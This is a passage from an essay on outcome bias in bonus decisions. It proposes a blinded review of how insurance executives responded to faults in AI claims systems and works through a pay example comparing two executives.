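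The first of those studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of its scenarios with 692 people, who read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the man chose the operation and others that his physician did. In each group, half read that it succeeded and half that it failed. They rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

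The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, even though the odds were the same. The gap was wider when the physician made the decision (1.81 versus 0.45). This is a little worrying for executives, who also make risky decisions on other people's behalf.

Asking committee members to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. In the same experiment, 44 people said that outcomes probably or definitely shouldn't count, but still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The group is too small for a precise estimate, but the bias clearly didn't disappear.

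Outcomes also affect how much people reward a decision-maker. In a laboratory game, 67 students each owned 100 points, and a partner decided how many of those points to gamble. The gamble had a two-in-three chance of losing the whole stake. Owners saw how much their partner had staked and knew that chance alone determined the result. They could then reward the partner with up to 100 points from a separate fund. Owners who had seen the result gave an average of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Owners who set the reward before seeing the result gave an average of 18.7 points when the gamble later won and 18.9 when it lost.

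Over time, such rewards could encourage bad decisions. In Loewenfeld's model, outcome bias can lead principals to reward the action they like least, if that action is the most likely to pay more than the alternatives. Installing an AI system that saves an insurer money in nineteen years out of twenty and ruins it in the other would be such an action. The executive who installed it would probably receive many good bonuses before the insurer was ruined.

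An independent assessment of the decision seems to reduce outcome bias. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports an experiment in which advice that removed doubt about the quality of a decision could eliminate the bias in people's judgments of it. But people who had received advice reacted more emotionally to bad outcomes than those who hadn't, after allowing for how good they thought the decision was. A committee with an independent score may therefore still want to punish an executive for a bad outcome.

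The committee should still give results some weight, because people also respond to what they expect others to judge. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that people judged more accurately when they were held accountable for how they reached their judgments than when they were held accountable for results. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in a much larger and longer experiment, which randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. People accountable for accuracy forecast better than people accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew. Holding people accountable for both led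 to better accuracy than accountability for reasoning alone, and better sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

Forecasters in a tournament find out whether they were right on many questions, while an executive may face only one serious AI fault in a year, so her results contain far less information about her judgment. That supports giving her decision record more weight than a forecaster's reasoning would deserve, but it doesn't justify ignoring her results.

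### A review that hides the outcome until the end

The committee should choose its criteria before the year starts, when nobody knows which executive they will favour. For the chief medical officer, it could ask how long a serious fault continued after someone in her department reported it, whether her response suited the evidence she had, and whether she told the risk committee on time. It should also decide in advance how much the review can change her bonus.

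At the end of the year, internal audit picks the cases, because an executive who picked her own would leave out the embarrassing ones. Suppose the department logged 12 serious warnings and several hundred minor ones. The auditors could review all 12 and a random 20 of the minor ones, including some that staff had closed as harmless. If they looked only at warnings that had ended badly, their choice of cases would let outcomes influence the review again.

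Staff then remove from each file everything recorded after the executive acted, or after a fixed date if she did nothing. In the specimen record, they would remove the rows on the appeal and the repair. Two reviewers from outside her department score every case independently. If each reviewer spends two hours on a case, 32 cases would take 128 hours in total.

Some outcomes will be too well known to hide from reviewers. The company could then bring in outside reviewers, or have its own reviewers write down what a sensible executive would have done before they discuss what happened. This is less effective than reviewers not knowing the result, but the experiments suggest that assessing the decision first is still worthwhile.

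The reviewers also have to separate what the executive controlled from what she didn't. A supplier may have taken six weeks to admit a fault, or the chief executive may have refused to pay for a repair. Such facts should excuse her only for not doing what they made impossible. For example, if she couldn't repair the system, she might still have been able to stop using it.

The executive should then see the file and the scores, and have a chance to respond to them. Records leave out phone calls and corridor conversations, and a warning can sit unread in her inbox while she is in hospital. If she has evidence of something like this, the reviewers can correct the score before they learn the outcome.

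The committee looks at the results only after that. It works out the ordinary bonus, adjusts it within the limit it set a year earlier, and writes down its reasons, including any for departing from the reviewers' score. The adjustment shouldn't always be final, because some warnings come to light only years later. Holmström's theory supports letting late information affect pay if it is valuable, and the committee can do this through malus.

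### Two executives with the same target bonus

Suppose the insurer has two executives, each with a target bonus of $400,000. Anna runs its plans for individuals, and Beth runs its plans for employers. On 1 March each of them learns that her claims system is wrongly refusing one kind of treatment. In a normal month, each system would wrongly refuse about five patients a day.

Anna investigates and, after 30 days, takes those claims away from the system. The fault would normally have affected about 150 patients by then, but an outbreak that month sends many more people for the treatment, and the system wrongly refuses 420 of them.

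Beth waits 120 days, which would normally affect about 600 patients. But a hospital strike postpones most of the treatments, so her system wrongly refuses only 90.

The bonus plan is based only on results, including harm to customers. It pays Anna 70% of her target ($280,000) and Beth 120% ($480,000), although Beth's delay was four times as long and exposed patients to four times the expected harm.

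The reviewers don't know how many patients either system refused. They give Anna the highest score and Beth the lowest. Beth objects that the supplier needed 90 days to produce a fix. Her records confirm this, but they also show that she could have sent the claims to human examiners on the first day, so the reviewers don't change her score.

The effect on pay depends on how much weight the committee gives the review:

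| Method | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Results alone | $280,000 | $480,000 |
| Results, then up to 10% more or less for the record | $308,000 | $432,000 |
| Results, then up to 30% more or less for the record | $364,000 | $336,000 |
| Record counts nine times as much as results | $460,000 | $300,000 |

The last row assumes a payout of 120% of target for the highest record score and 70% for the lowest, the same percentages paid for results.

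A 10% modifier, like the one at Ralph Lauren, leaves Beth $124,000 ahead. The modifier's limit would have to be above 26% for Anna to earn more. A committee should test a plan on examples like this before adopting it, because a small modifier may look responsible in the proxy statement without giving anyone a reason to act sooner.

The nine-to-one formula makes the largest adjustment, but it depends on variances that the committee can only estimate, and it assumes that neither executive embellished her record. A limit of about 30% seems sensible for a first attempt, because it reverses the order in this case and still uses results as the starting point for both bonuses.

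The committee should also not base pay on speed alone. An executive who switched a system off at every weak alarm would always act within 30 days, but could leave thousands of patients waiting for human examiners. The random sample of minor warnings helps catch this because it includes cases where the right response was to leave the system running.

### Directors' pay after a failure

Some evidence suggests that boards already adjust pay according to how clearly they can assign responsibility, though it concerns directors' pay rather than executives'. In *Paying for Failure*, Dasgupta, Shao and Xia (2025) studied the pay of non-executive directors at US companies in the three years before and after a failure. They compared it with pay at companies in the same industry that had not had that kind of failure. Their sample included 362 major environmental enforcement cases, 31 product recalls,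 42 financial misstatements and 152 cyberattacks.

Average director pay fell relative to the comparison companies, by about 15% (roughly $42,000 per director) after the environmental cases and about 14% after the recalls. After misstatements, total pay fell for members of the audit committee and of the nominating and governance committee, but not significantly for other directors. Pay did not change systematically after cyberattacks.

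They argue that boards spread the consequences when they can't trace a failure to particular people. A 2026 summary of the work by Dasgupta and colleagues calls this the "many-hands" problem. Responsibility for the accounts is easier to trace, because specific committees oversee them. Boards may see a cyberattack as something outsiders did to the company.

"Cut" may be too strong a word, because Dasgupta and colleagues' revised abstract describes director pay as rising more slowly after environmental cases, particularly where it had been rising fast. There were also few recalls and misstatements. A significant fall for one group of directors but not for another is weaker evidence that the groups differ than a direct comparison would be.

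Toxic emissions fell at the companies that had broken environmental rules. The researchers take this as a sign that the pay changes were more than symbolic. They may be right, but a company that has just paid a large environmental fine has good reason to cut its emissions whatever it pays its directors.

If executives' pay follows the same pattern, a board without good records would probably respond to an AI failure by reducing every executive's bonus, as Qantas did after its data theft, or by blaming the supplier and leaving bonuses unchanged. Records would let the board assign responsibility more precisely, though not always to one person. If they show that five executives read the same warning and each assumed another would deal with it, a shared cut is right.

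### Defensive records, blame and lawsuits

Executives who know that reviewers will read their files may shape those files to look good. One could commission a study of every warning and record her "deep concern" each time, so that her file looks diligent whatever she does. Reviewers can counter this by giving credit only for steps that changed something. Another could let her staff know that she prefers to hear bad news by phone. The company can counter this by measuring her response time from when anyone in her department discovers the fault, whether or not the warning reaches her in writing.

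Ding, Lin and colleagues studied how directors behave after a regulator penalises another director in their network. The penalised directors' total salary fell by an estimated 58%, and they held 52% fewer independent directorships. Directors who had observed a penalty dissented more often, especially at riskier companies, but the evidence did not suggest that they were dissenting indiscriminately to protect themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, though executives may be more tempted to record concerns just to protect themselves, because adding a worried note to a file is much easier than opposing colleagues.

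The blame could also fall on the last person to handle the decision. The specimen record names the doctor who accepted the refusal but has no field for the manager who decided how many files that doctor had to review. A pay review should therefore start from management's record, which can show who set the workload, approved the new version and closed the warning. The review should cover only executives, since a claims examiner has little power over how the system works.

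The review could still make the company a more unpleasant place to work. Reviewers can't judge an executive's response to a warning without reading what her staff wrote, and employees who know this may write less. The company should limit reviewers to documents about the sampled warnings, tell employees who will read them, and keep individual employees' times and scores out of the committee's papers. It is reasonable to scrutinize an executive with a $400,000 bonus at stake more closely than her staff, but she shouldn't have to hand over every message she has sent.

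The hardest objection to answer is that the review creates evidence for people who sue. If the committee writes that Beth left a known fault running for 120 days without good reason, a patient's lawyer will want to quote it. Shareholders may get to see it too, because a pay decision is a committee action and the papers behind it should fall within the records that Section 220 opens to inspection. Putting lawyers in charge of the review might protect some of the papers, but an annual review to set bonuses doesn't look much like legal advice.

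The insurer can reduce the risk by keeping to facts and dates, leaving out legal conclusions, and paying the patients what it owes them before it settles the bonuses. Refusing to look wouldn't avoid the risk, because Beth's warning, the supplier's messages and the 120 days of refusals are already in the company's files. If a patient sued, a committee that had never read them would have to explain why it paid her $80,000 more than her target.
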